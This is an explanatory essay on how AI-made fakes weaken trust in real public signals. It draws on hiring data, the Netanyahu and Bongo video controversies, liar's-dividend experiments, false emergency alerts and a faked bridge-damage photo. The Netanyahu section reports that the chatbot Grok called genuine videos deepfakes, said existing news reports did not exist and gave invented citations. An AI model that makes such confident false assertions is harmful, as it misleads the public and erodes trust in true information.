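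So AI that degrades a good public signal will usually do harm, and more harm if people don't notice. Suppose that forgeries cut the precision of an official forecast from 4 to 1, with the other numbers as in the table. The average squared error rises from 0.23 to 0.72 if people realise this and rely on the forecast less, and to 0.91 if they trust it as much as before. Some distrust protects people in this model because they can rely a little more on their own observations. In the statue example, the same distrust can keep everyone at home because people can only go or stay.

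### Why the cost of faking matters

The calculations so far take the number of forgeries as given, but that number depends partly on how much a forgery costs. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can show that a person has a certain quality. The action must be cheap enough for people who have the quality and too expensive for those who don't.

Suppose a job applicant gains 10 units of benefit from being taken for an able worker. Writing a carefully tailored cover letter takes 4 units of time and effort for an able applicant and 12 for a weak one, measured on the same scale. Only able applicants write such letters, so an employer who receives one knows that the applicant is able. Now suppose AI cuts the effort to 1 and 1.25 units, so both kinds of applicant write the letter. If 30% of applicants are able, an employer who reads a good letter still knows only that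 its writer has a 30% chance of being able.

Able applicants may be able to distinguish themselves again by doing more. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) analyses a model in which AI saves weak applicants more effort than able ones. This makes imitation easier, but weak applicants still have to work harder than able ones. With the numbers above, a weak applicant gives up once standing out requires the equivalent of eight letters. An able applicant can still write that much, but doing so takes 8 units of effort, twice the original amount. Employers learn as much as they did before AI, and able applicants are worse off. If AI made the work effortless for everyone, no amount of writing would separate the two groups. Vaccari also finds that evidence that is harder for AI to imitate, such as a supervised work trial, can replace some of the extra writing.

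Some official signals have similarly relied on being harder for a forger to produce than for the real sender. A broadcaster could easily put a familiar presenter in a studio, while a forger could hardly do so at all. Until recently, a criminal would also have found it very hard to stage a video meeting like the one in the Hong Kong fraud.

When alerts are easy to fake, forgery might limit itself to some extent, because a fraudster who needs people to act on fake alerts gains nothing once they ignore all alerts. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants people to ignore the real ones.

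### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests Spence's idea on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers, and compares applications from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the website began offering some paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them, and the data record who used it.

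Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the writer had tailored it to the job. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. They measured effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT the average was about a minute and a half, so the effort that made these proposals informative was quite small.

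Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even when they compared proposals by the same person. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance of finishing it with a five-star rating.

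All of these relationships weakened after ChatGPT, and some disappeared:

- Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT.
- Among those AI-written proposals, the ones that took more time scored lower.
- By the spring and summer of 2024, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth only about a $15 price cut.
- A hired worker's score no longer predicted whether the job would end with five stars, although the time spent on the application still did.

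The number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63. The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers lost interest because they could learn less from the differences.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Without informative proposals, employers relied more on price, which put able workers at a disadvantage because they tended to charge more. Reputation and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for proposals, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

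Those figures describe a complete loss of the signal, but the observed loss was only partial, since employers still paid something for a better proposal in 2024. The observed changes come from a before-and-after comparison on one website. AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well workers did them, and newcomers sent a larger share of applications in the later period. But the average score of proposals from the same workers jumped just when the website introduced its tool, which is good evidence that AI raised the scores. The results on completed jobs are less certain because they cover only workers whom employers hired, and only 1,659 of them in the later period.

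Other research mostly supports this. Vaccari reports that *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also found that written applications had become less informative and that employers had shifted towards work histories. However, Vaccari also cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing help that did not use generative AI increased hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied.

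Even in the simulation, total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1%, and employers did slightly better because they paid less. Unlike the resident and the driver, each employer could switch to another way of choosing workers without waiting for other employers to do the same.

Galdin and Silbert also distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. All applicants want the job, so they have a reason to use AI to look as good as possible. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more fully may help suitable workers find it. Likewise, a weather agency could use AI to write clearer warnings without making them less credible, provided people could tell which warnings came from the agency.

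## Do people stop believing true official statements?

Employers who could no longer learn much from cover letters looked at work histories instead. A government has fewer alternatives when it needs the public to believe something few people can check, such as that its leader is alive and well. Gabon's government had this problem at the end of 2018, and Israel's had it in March 2026. In both countries, the leader appeared in a video that was very probably genuine, but some viewers dismissed it as a deepfake. Gabon had an attempted coup a week later, while Israel's institutions carried on as before.

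### Nine days in March 2026

The rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died began in the second week of the US-Israeli war with Iran, and AI played no part in it at first. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces the rumour day by day. On 9 March people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother, and shared unrelated footage of a fire. Others noticed that two American envoys had cancelled a trip to Israel. On 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and someone posted a video of a man who looked like him lying on a mound of rubble. The video was probably AI-generated, because one of the rescue workers in it vanished.

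On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, taking questions from reporters by video link. In a blurry still from the recording, part of his palm looked like a sixth finger. AI image generators are known for adding extra fingers, so people concluded that the press conference was fake and that Netanyahu was dead. The next day Tuquero checked the full recording and found five fingers on each hand (*No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, 2026). Reuters, Bloomberg, Al Jazeera and the New York Times had also reported on the press conference.

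On 13 March, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave users the opposite answer. It called the six fingers "a classic AI artifact" and added that searches had found no matching video from any mainstream outlet, according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026). The same day, an account posted a forged screenshot in which the prime minister's office appeared to describe his status as unconfirmed. Another post, which drew 8.3 million views, announced his death, citing as evidence that the US treasury secretary had broken off a television interview to see the president.

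Netanyahu answered the rumours on 15 March with a video from a café outside Jerusalem, in which he joked about them and held up both hands. Reuters matched the room to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photos and videos the café had posted (CP24, 2026). Grok labelled the clip a deepfake in its replies to users, with the claim that "nothing like this real event exists" (IBTimes UK, *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*, 2026). Sceptics objected that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, though it actually showed 2026.

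A third video followed on 16 March and showed Netanyahu greeting passers-by outdoors. Viewers noticed that a ring seemed to disappear from his finger, most likely because of video compression. Users of Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, attached a note calling the footage fake. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said President Trump had asked him to check that the prime minister was all right.

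### What failed, and what kept working

The videos did not convince the people who were most vocal about them. Chowdhury describes a loop in which each new clip gave sceptics more frames to search for glitches. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime disinformation, told Chowdhury that people whose evidence was disproved moved on to the next supposed clue. It is hard to say how many people this describes. Tuquero counted 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count can include people who were mocking or correcting the rumour, so it is weak evidence of what most Israelis believed.

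Checking with AI tools also failed, and Grok's failure was the worst. Users got replies from Grok saying that certain news reports did not exist, though a simple search would have found them. The replies were public, so anyone who saw one could assume that many others had too, which gave the error some of the publicity of an official statement. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that people use such tools because they see them as neutral judges. Gregory also described cases from Iran in which Grok supported false claims with invented citations to the New York Times and Al Jazeera.

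Specialist software did better, but only with experts to interpret it. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the café video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, who all judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools had flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed these to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, a judgement most people asking a chatbot could not make.

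Older methods of checking still worked well. Reuters relied on pictures taken before the event and on a non-government witness, the café. No news organisation reported the forged statement from the prime minister's office. Israeli officials kept publishing updates about security briefings and visits to damaged areas, and the country held an election on 27 October. Ministers and generals could presumably meet or telephone Netanyahu, so they did not need to examine his fingers in images.

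AI weakened one signal for some of its audience, but there is no evidence that institutions lost the ability to act together. This was a fairly mild test, though, because Israelis could take shelter from a missile without first agreeing that the prime minister was alive. They would depend much more on such a video if a leader had to use it to announce a ceasefire or deny having ordered a surrender.

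Videos involving Netanyahu continued to cause trouble after this episode. In July he posted an AI-made campaign video of his rival Gadi Eisenkot running towards a young man and then turning away. *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* (Fox, 2026) reports that many viewers thought the young man resembled Eisenkot's son, who was killed in Gaza. Anyone who remembers that video has a reason to check the next one Netanyahu posts more carefully. After the October election, a viral clip seemed to show an attack on Netanyahu. The hoax didn't need AI, because the clip was blurry footage of a different politician in Bulgaria in 2013, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026).

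### Gabon's New Year address

Gabon is the usual example of what can happen when people doubt a genuine video. President Ali Bongo went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and did not return for months. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that the government released little more than a few photographs and a silent video. The vice-president did not announce until 9 December that Bongo had suffered a stroke, and by then some people thought he was dead.

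On 31 December 2018 the government released a video of Bongo giving his New Year address. He looked stiff, his eyes moved out of step with his jaw, and he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, argued that the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers went on state radio and announced a "national restoration council". The government put down the coup within hours.

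Nobody has shown that the video of Bongo was fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought the video was not a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, still believed that the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain his appearance. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

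The soldiers' complaints about Bongo's video address make sense only if they believed the man in it was Bongo. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reports their leader's statement that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes the plotters as condemning those who had put on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". These statements are evidence against the widespread claim, repeated in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), that the deepfake allegation helped cause the coup attempt.

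It is well documented that the government kept quiet for months, that the address looked strange, that an opponent called it a deepfake, and that the plotters mentioned the address. It is an inference that the deepfake allegation moved the soldiers to act, and their statements count against it. The address may instead have mattered because it helped soldiers coordinate. A coup is a coordination game, because a soldier who rebels alone is likely to end up in prison or dead. Officers who had privately wondered about Bongo's health now knew that the rest of the army had watched the same address. This is also speculation, but it fits what the plotters said better than the deepfake explanation does.

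The two governments also started from different positions. Gabon's constitution required the president of the Senate to take over if the president was unfit to rule, with an election to follow within 60 days. Bongo's critics therefore thought that his family, which had held power since 1967, had a strong motive to lie. Netanyahu was out of sight for days rather than months, and a café, an ambassador and many foreign journalists could vouch for him. People in Gabon had few other signals to rely on, and later in 2019 the authorities reduced them further by withdrawing the accreditation of Radio France International's correspondent and threatening Bloomberg with legal action over reports on Bongo's health. Two cases can't prove that silence and censorship did more harm than deepfakes, although the silence in Gabon came first.

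### The liar's dividend

Netanyahu was telling the truth, and other people used the existence of deepfakes to reject it. A politician caught on camera can deliberately use the same excuse to dismiss real footage. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend".

Some of this gain would exist even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose viewers think a politician is equally likely to be guilty or innocent of taking a bribe, and then a video appears that shows it happening. The chance of such a video appearing is 50% if the politician is guilty and 0.5% if the politician is innocent, since it would then have to be fake. Viewers should therefore be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 99%, sure of guilt. If fakes become so easy to make that the 0.5% rises to 25%, they should be only 67% sure. The politician's denial adds no information, because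 guilty and innocent politicians would both deny it, but it may remind viewers to take fakes into account.

Politicians used this tactic before deepfakes were convincing. Schiff and colleagues cite Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, who responded to images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by pointing out that fake photos were going around. They call this informational uncertainty, because it implies that nobody can be sure what is real. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, instead accused opponents of releasing "phony" tapes to damage him. Schiff and colleagues call that oppositional rallying, because the politician is asking supporters to defend their side.

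Five online experiments tested both approaches with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that dismissed the story as misinformation. The table shows how much the statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations.

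| Politician's claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is real | 0.17 | No clear effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | No clear effect in 2021; 0.14 in 2022 |

Claims of misinformation reduced the damage from scandals reported in writing. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read of a scandal and got no response said they would not support the politician. That share fell to 32% to 34% among those who read a claim of misinformation. Even voters from the other party became somewhat less hostile. In the last experiment, which asked most clearly about belief, such claims lowered the share who thought the politician had really made the remark from 44% to about 36%.

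Video withstood denials much better than written stories did, at least at the time. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the one exception, in November 2022, may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes or the heated mood just after an election. The comparison is imperfect because politicians in the video version had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, which is bolder than denying a written story. The dividend may also owe little to AI, because a claim of misinformation won more support than an apology, but the experiment could not show that it won more than a plain denial.

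None of these claims lowered trust in the media compared with no response, although only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claim trusted the media. One lie about one scandal might also be too little to change a general attitude.

### Newer evidence on genuine video

The advantage of video may be shrinking. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. The participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.4 and the other's at 4.1, while those who read an apology rated both at 3.0.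 Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

That is a large effect, but comparing the lie with an apology favours the liar. Someone who apologises confirms that the video is real and accepts the blame for it, so the gap partly reflects the harm an apology does to the person making it. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the gain came from people believing the video was fake. No group saw the video without a response, so the experiment can't show how much the lie reduced belief in real footage. Trust in the media did not differ clearly between the groups. In the one American experiment that also used an apology for comparison, it was slightly lower (by 0.12 standard deviations) after the claim of misinformation.

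People may also doubt real footage when no one has denied it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that deepfakes exist, which made no claim about this video. They rated the official's guilt at 1.49 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.18 among people who saw no warning. Yet they were no more likely to call the video a deepfake. The warning seems to have made them a little more cautious about judging the official guilty, without changing their minds about whether the video was real.

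Clark and Lewandowsky also told some people, falsely, that this real video had been flagged as a deepfake, which is roughly what Grok did to the café video. Belief that the video was fake rose sharply, but the average guilt rating was still 1.29, compared with −0.29 among people who had seen a version with the confession drowned out by noise, so the falsely flagged video kept most of its influence. In another experiment, in which a social media personality confesses to eating meat, a false flag had no clear effect on either measure. The groups had only about 40 to 60 people each, and the characters were fictional, so participants had little reason to care whether they were right.

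How people learn about deepfakes also seems to matter. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them more suspicious of real ones. In earlier research it cites, repeated training led people to call more images synthetic, probably because the training included no real ones. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments, includes work by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which deepfakes increased distrust of news. Awareness of fakes can therefore lower belief in true material, but the effects are mostly modest.

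### What newspaper readers did

Most of these experiments measured what people said just after seeing a video. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, that also tracked what readers did over the following months. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took an online quiz offered to visitors and subscribers. Nearly all of them were subscribers. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken.

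Readers got 28% of the questions on the AI quiz right, barely better than guessing among the four answers, compared with 88% on the geography quiz. Those who took the AI quiz became more worried about disinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted every news source slightly less. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper that gave them the quiz, fell by about 0.02 points on a scale where the average was 2.9 out of 3.

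But the people who took the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Campante and colleagues could follow about 6,000 of the participants on its website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the quiz visited 2.5% more often than the comparison group, although this difference faded within weeks. The difference in subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of those who had taken the quiz.

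Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose between sources. Suppose the variance of a good newspaper's errors is 1 and that of a typical social media feed is 1.5. AI fakes add 1 to the feed's variance but only 0.2 to the newspaper's, because its journalists catch most of them. The newspaper's variance is now 1.2, so it makes sense for readers to trust it a little less. The feed's variance is now 2.5, which is more than twice the newspaper's, up from one and a half times, so it also makes sense for them to rely on the newspaper more.

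The readers who had just failed to recognise deepfakes cancelled fewer subscriptions. If deepfakes made people give up on all information, these readers should have cancelled more, so the result is evidence against the idea that deepfakes must lead to a general collapse of trust. Surveys alone would have missed this, because readers reported lower trust and no change in what they were willing to pay. The drop in trust also seems to have been temporary, as a follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining difference in trust or worry.

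The result comes from people who already paid for a newspaper they trusted. People without such a source, like many in Gabon in 2018, may have nowhere to turn for reliable news. The result also depends on the newspaper's journalists continuing to catch most fakes, since in the model a source that makes as many errors as its rivals loses readers. A shared signal has to reach readers' neighbours too, but Campante and colleagues measured only what readers themselves trusted, not what they thought others trusted.

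## What happens when emergency warnings cannot be trusted?

People who receive an emergency alert may have only minutes to decide whether to trust it, and most have no way to check it themselves. On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to seek shelter and the words "This is not a drill." The state's emergency agency had sent the false alert by mistake, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

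### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Hawaii's emergency management agency had been rehearsing for a missile attack for months, often without telling staff in advance. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) explained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates emergency alerts on phones and in broadcasts, what went wrong on the morning of the false alert. The night supervisor decided to run a surprise drill for the day shift as it took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing staff, so nobody was overseeing the new shift when the drill began.

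The night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of having missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real, but refused to speak to the FCC's investigators. The officer chose the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which also appeared before tests, and the officer clicked yes.

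When an officer in Hawaii sent a false missile alert, the other officers knew it was a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that the alert would never have gone out if the agency had required a second person to approve it. The agency realised its mistake within about a minute but took much longer to correct it.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
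| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops its systems from repeating the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile |
| 8:24 | The governor reposts the message, having not known his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction by phone and broadcast |
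| 8:31 | An official starts creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it |

When Hawaii's emergency management agency cancelled its false alert at 8:12, the alert stayed on phones that had already received it, and the cancellation did not tell people they were safe. The agency had not considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure or prepared text for correcting one. Staff telephoned broadcasters and county officials while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

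The first corrections on Twitter were accurate but less public than the alert. Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, had posted one by 8:19, according to Government Technology's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust*. Someone who read it knew there was no missile, but not whether relatives, neighbours or the driver of the next car knew. A phone alert reaches most people at once, and they can hear each other's phones go off. That is a good reason to send a correction by the same route as the false alert, which McGinnis said the FCC would recommend.

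### What people did, and what they said about trust

MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) reported that more than 5,000 calls overwhelmed the emergency line on Oahu. McGinnis described "widespread panic". But University of Delaware researchers saw much less panic than they had expected, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers find less panic than expected after Hawaii missile alert*.

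*'Death was not in the agenda for the day'* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people about what they did after the alert. Most did not take shelter straight away, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research. They checked the news and social media and looked at what other people were doing, which disaster researchers call "social milling". Government researchers found the same kind of checking in 14,530 Twitter posts from that morning (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). Before the correction, people asked whether the threat was real and where the news reports were. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only afterwards, when people asked how they could believe the next alert.

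Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting, can protect people from a false alert, but it would have used up time if the missile had been real. It also shows that even an almost perfectly public alert may not be enough to make people act. People wanted a second source even though the official warning had no record of being wrong about missiles.

Some of DeYoung's respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency. Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, so the damage may have been mostly confined to one kind of alert. They were volunteers recruited through social media and email, and people with strong feelings about the alert may have been more likely to take part. Lisa Fowlkes, a senior FCC official, told Congress that the mistake had "damaged the credibility of alert messaging"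 (Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*). That is plausible, but the surveys and tweets only record what people said after one false alarm, so they don't show how people responded to the next real warning. Tornado warnings provide much better evidence on that, because American forecasters often issue false ones.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

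The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are not followed by the event they warn of. For US tornado warnings, it averages about 75%. Forecasters also miss about three in ten tornadoes. Unless their forecasts improve, they can issue fewer false alarms only by missing more tornadoes.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that false alarms increase deaths from tornadoes. They compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

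Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualty counts that people in those areas were ignoring warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people directly, telephoning 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado or a warning, usually within a month of the event. Where the county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, which would reduce an even chance of acting to 45%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower, which would reduce an even chance to 38%.

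A larger study contradicts this apparently strong support for Simmons and Sutter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. The false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged 87% to 88%, and it did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. The odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher for each 10-point increase in the ratio, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the reported p-values, the data could be consistent with a fall of up to about 6%, but not with the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found.

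In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze, and some got advice from a decision aid. When the aid gave nine more false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were wrong, people were less likely to follow it. The effect was moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lim and colleagues note that reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance in the experiment.

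### Why the studies disagree

People don't know the false alarm ratio in their area, so they can't be responding to it directly. Lim's participants guessed 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and people in counties with more false alarms did not guess higher. Trainor and colleagues also found that almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10. The actual ratio predicted what people did, but their impression of it did not. Perhaps false alarms affect people without their noticing. Or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way, such as how their sirens work or what their storms look like, and that difference explains the behavior.

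The studies also measured behaviour differently. Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning that people could still remember well, but only 11% of sampled households responded, and they urged "significant caution" about their result. Lim and colleagues had more participants but asked them how they had responded to a past tornado, which may have been long ago. Casualty records don't depend on memory, but they also reflect many things other than how people respond to warnings.

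The perceived cause of false alarms may matter more than their number. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a single warning was wrong usually respond just as well to the next. Over time, though, warnings become less effective for hazards with a high false alarm ratio. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course or weakened. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and a few of them thought the forecasters were lying. A warning about a tornado that touches down in the next county is easier to forgive than a siren that keeps going off because of a fault. After repeated faulty alarms in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find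 out whether the alarm was real.

A false alarm also matters less when responding to it takes little effort. Going into a hallway for twenty minutes is worth it even if three warnings in four are false, because a tornado can kill. It also protects people just as well whether or not their neighbours take shelter. The resident and the driver in New Orleans could tolerate far fewer false alarms, because a wasted trip was a greater burden and each also needed the other to come. Research on tornado warnings therefore probably understates how much false alarms could damage an evacuation that needs people to act together. Trainor and Lim asked people what they had done, but not whether they expected their neighbours to do the same.

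Reducing false alarms can mean missing more storms. By 2017 forecasters had set a higher bar for issuing tornado warnings, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons saw merit in the change, but his own estimates with Sutter suggest that giving up earlier warnings for fewer false alarms would save few lives overall, because each saves about the same number of people.

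### The bridge in Lancaster

AI also lets outsiders create false alarms. On a Wednesday night in December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook parts of northwest England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture soon spread on social media, apparently showing severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was a fake, probably made with AI. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*.

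A member of Parliament asked how the government would stop this from happening again. In a written answer, *Railways* (Hendy, 2025), the minister explained that Network Rail had treated the picture "like any unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from a passer-by. Network Rail slows or stops trains after such a report and sends someone to look, while other staff check the report against cameras, sensors on the structure and what drivers have seen.

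Stopping trains to check the report was reasonable. Suppose a stoppage costs £50,000 and a train on a broken bridge would cost £500 million in lives and damage. Network Rail should then check any report with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, and any realistic sums would give a similar answer. The forger had also chosen a moment just after an earthquake, when a picture of a broken bridge is far more believable.

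*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* makes the same argument for automatic earthquake alerts. If slowing a train or opening a fire station door causes little disruption compared with the damage it could prevent, users should accept many false alerts to miss fewer real ones. Participants at a workshop in Japan similarly argued that officials should send alerts even if they sometimes "swing and miss", according to *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*.

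Fake reports cause trouble when there are more reports than crews can check. Suppose one crew can inspect eight bridges a day, and forgers send in 19 fake reports along with one real one. If the crew picks at random, it has a 40% chance of reaching the broken bridge that day. Closing all 20 bridges until the crew has inspected them would keep passengers safe, but would also let the forgers shut down much of the network. Ignoring reports from the public would keep trains running, but would also let them cross a bridge that really was broken.

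Quick checks are the best solution to this problem. If staff can use cameras to rule out 14 of the fakes within minutes, the crew can inspect the remaining six bridges the same day. A chatbot also helped identify the Lancaster picture as manipulated, according to a summary of BBC coverage in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*. But given Grok's mistakes about Netanyahu, it would be unwise to reopen a bridge based only on a chatbot's assessment.

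Unlike most households, Network Rail could send someone to look at the bridge, and its signallers could stop every train without persuading each driver that the picture was real. The fake wasted time and money, but the railway's response remained coordinated.

### Ninety days without power

In November 2026, rumours in the United States led people to treat a genuine official signal as evidence of a disaster. Microsoft's services failed from 12 to 14 November. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country after a contractor's work on a router in Arkansas went wrong. Several large banks had technical problems on 16 November, as did Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network on 17 November. CNN reported that Iran might be planning an attack in Washington with a radioactive "dirty bomb", which Iran denied.

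On 17 November, the government interrupted television and radio across the country to test its alert system. It had announced the test in September, and federal rules require one at least every three years. But to people who already suspected that the outages were connected, the test looked like preparation for something worse. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes TikTok videos that predicted a 90-day blackout starting that day and told viewers to stock up on food, water and medicine. Some posts cited a real military programme to help bases run for at least 90 days without the civilian power grid, which may be where the number came from.

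One popular video used altered footage of President Trump at a news conference on 9 November to make him seem to announce the blackout. The account that shared it also encouraged people to buy cryptocurrency before the emergency. Watford doesn't report whether anyone used AI to make the video, and simple editing can sometimes achieve the same effect.

Officials answered quickly, but not always clearly. FEMA joked on Facebook that it loved "a good fan theory" but said there was "no secret emergency". The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said people did not need to stockpile. Vice President JD Vance agreed that no crisis was coming, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything". That advice was sensible, but anyone looking for a hint of a crisis could have found one in it. Britain's own campaign, launched in October, added to the confusion by suggesting that households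 keep three days' supplies.

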